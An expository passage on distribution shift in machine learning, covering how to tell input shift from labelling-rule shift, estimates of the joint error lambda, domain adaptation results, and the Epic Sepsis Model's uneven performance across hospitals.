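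However, pairing can make an unchanged rule look changed. Suppose the labels switch from −1 to +1 at 0.5 in both populations, but all training inputs lie below 0.5 and all test inputs above it. Every pair then has opposite labels, so the measured change of rule is as large as possible. Random label errors also inflate the measured change. If one label in ten is flipped at random, two independent labels of the same input differ 18% of the time even when nothing has shifted. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this excess, but some of the change they measured between enzyme families may still come from noise or different inputs.

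Other measures can also fail to separate a change in the inputs from a change in the rule. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) tests several of them on 202 pairs of datasets, constructed so that the kind of change is known. When only the inputs changed, five measures rose 36% to 64% as much as they did when the rule changed. The paper's own measure hardly rose. This result supports using it on real data, although real shifts may be less tidy than constructed ones.

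Even a correct split describes only the recorded inputs. Leest and colleagues point out that if a program at the earlier music service records active customers as inactive, the chance of cancelling at a given *recorded* level of activity changes. The split would attribute the loss to a changed rule, but the remedy is to repair the program.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the features responsible for a change in the labeling rule. On real tabular data, changing how a model uses just a few features often accounts well for the loss in performance. This could help find a faulty or redefined measurement, but the method needs labels from both populations.

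### Measuring the joint error

None of these splits measures λ. Researchers estimate it by training one classifier on labelled examples from both distributions and adding its errors on the two. This sum is an upper bound on λ, because another classifier in the class may have a lower total error.

Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, did this for many pairs of datasets from five collections of images and text. The sum was usually close to zero when they counted errors on the examples used to train the joint classifier. When they used held-out examples and added a margin for sampling error, the sums varied widely, and many were large.

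Neither result shows how large λ usually is. A flexible network can fit its own training examples even if it does badly on new ones, so the low sums are too optimistic. The margin, however, can make a small λ look large. With 200 held-out examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 0.19 even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Some of the pairs also had no shift, and in others the test data was random, so the pairs don't represent the shifts that occur in practice.

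The same researchers checked how well unlabelled inputs predict a change in error. They ranked the dataset pairs by an approximate discrepancy and by how much a classifier's error differed between the two datasets. The rank correlation was 0.54 with the global discrepancy and 0.58 with the localized one. For the Amazon product reviews alone, these fell to −0.05 and 0.41. Inputs were therefore somewhat predictive overall, but unreliable for a particular kind of data.

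### Joint error on invariant features

Theory shows that making training and test features look alike can raise λ. *Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) measured whether this happens in practice on VisDA-2017, where the training images are synthetic and the test images are real. The paper compared features from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, with features from two adversarial methods, a domain-adversarial network (DANN) and Maximum Classifier Discrepancy. Both methods adapt the features to the unlabelled test images.

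For each set, they trained a new classifier on labelled examples from both distributions and added up its errors. The joint error was substantially higher with either adversarial method than with the ordinary pretrained features. The researchers think this is because removing the differences between synthetic and real images also removes information that separates the categories. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports a similar increase for DANN over features from AlexNet, an older network, on two collections of office objects.

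Adaptation can improve a classifier's test accuracy even when it increases the joint error. One of the office tasks uses product pictures from Amazon for training and webcam pictures for testing. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* found that DANN increased the joint error on this task, but in *Transferable Adversarial Training*'s experiments with ResNet-50, DANN raised test accuracy from 68.4% to 82.6%. The better match between the features probably outweighed the increase in joint error, but without test labels nobody could have known that it would.

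One proposed way around this is to estimate λ by treating the classifier's confident predictions on test inputs as labels, which *How does the Combined Risk Affect the Performance of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as a simple solution. But if the classifier is confident and wrong, the estimate will be low when λ is high.

### A sepsis model across hospitals

Even with labels, it can be hard to identify the kind of shift, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. The model is meant to warn doctors early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on outside data in 2021, and *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) summarises their results. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a random patient with sepsis received a higher score than a random patient without it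 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Later evaluations confirmed that performance was often poor and varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines data on more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and finds an average AUC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), AUCs in external evaluations ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

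These figures don't show which kind of shift was responsible. Hospitals may treat different patients or order different tests, which would change the inputs. They may also define sepsis differently, which would change the labelling rule. Epic's original figures could have been too high even without a shift. A test on the inputs could have detected different patients or measurements, but to be useful it would also have had to accept the hospitals where the model worked well. It could not have detected a different definition of sepsis applied to the same records.

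Changing the definition of a label between training and test can force the joint error λ above zero. Suppose 7% of patients have sepsis by the training definition, 5% by the test definition and 4% by both. The definitions then disagree on 3% + 1% = 4% of patients, and any classifier is wrong about each of those patients under one of the definitions. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and test, every classifier's two errors add up to at least 0.04, so λ is at least 0.04 for any concept class.

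Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, using an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Training on local labels may explain much of the improvement, but the model and the sepsis definition also changed. Results still varied between institutions, and most alerts were false, so the researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

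The sepsis results also show why a small λ can be uninformative when a disease is rare. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the first version in the 2021 test detected 33, missed 67 and produced about 242 false alerts. It therefore made about 309 mistakes, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have made only 100. If 7% of patients have sepsis at both the training and the test hospital, a model that never raises an alert has an error of 0.07 at each, so λ is at most 0.14. A certified error of 0.14 would not protect patients, because even a model that misses every case has an error of only 0.07.

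### Richer classes and stricter tests

λ depends on the concept class. A value measured with a neural network is weak evidence about λ for halfspaces or small decision trees, the classes for which efficient TDS learners exist. A richer class can only lower λ, but it makes the test on inputs stricter.

The earlier task that thresholds cannot express is an exact example of the exchange. In that task, the fixed rule gives +1 only to inputs from 0.5 up to 0.75, all test inputs lie above 0.75, and the learner outputs the threshold at 0.5.

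| Concept class | λ | Localized discrepancy | Bound on test error | Decision of the disagreement-region test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Accept |
| Intervals | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reject |

With thresholds, the learner accepts and is wrong on every test input. With intervals, some classifiers that fit the training data end at 0.75 and others continue to 1, so the learner can detect that the test labels are uncertain, and it rejects. Using the richer class moves a third of the bound from λ, which the learner can't measure, to the discrepancy, which it can.

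The drawback is that the learner for intervals would reject the same test inputs even if their true labels were all +1, when the threshold at 0.5 would be perfect. And when the same inputs have different labels in training and testing, as the census data suggests is common, even the richest class cannot reduce the joint error λ to zero.
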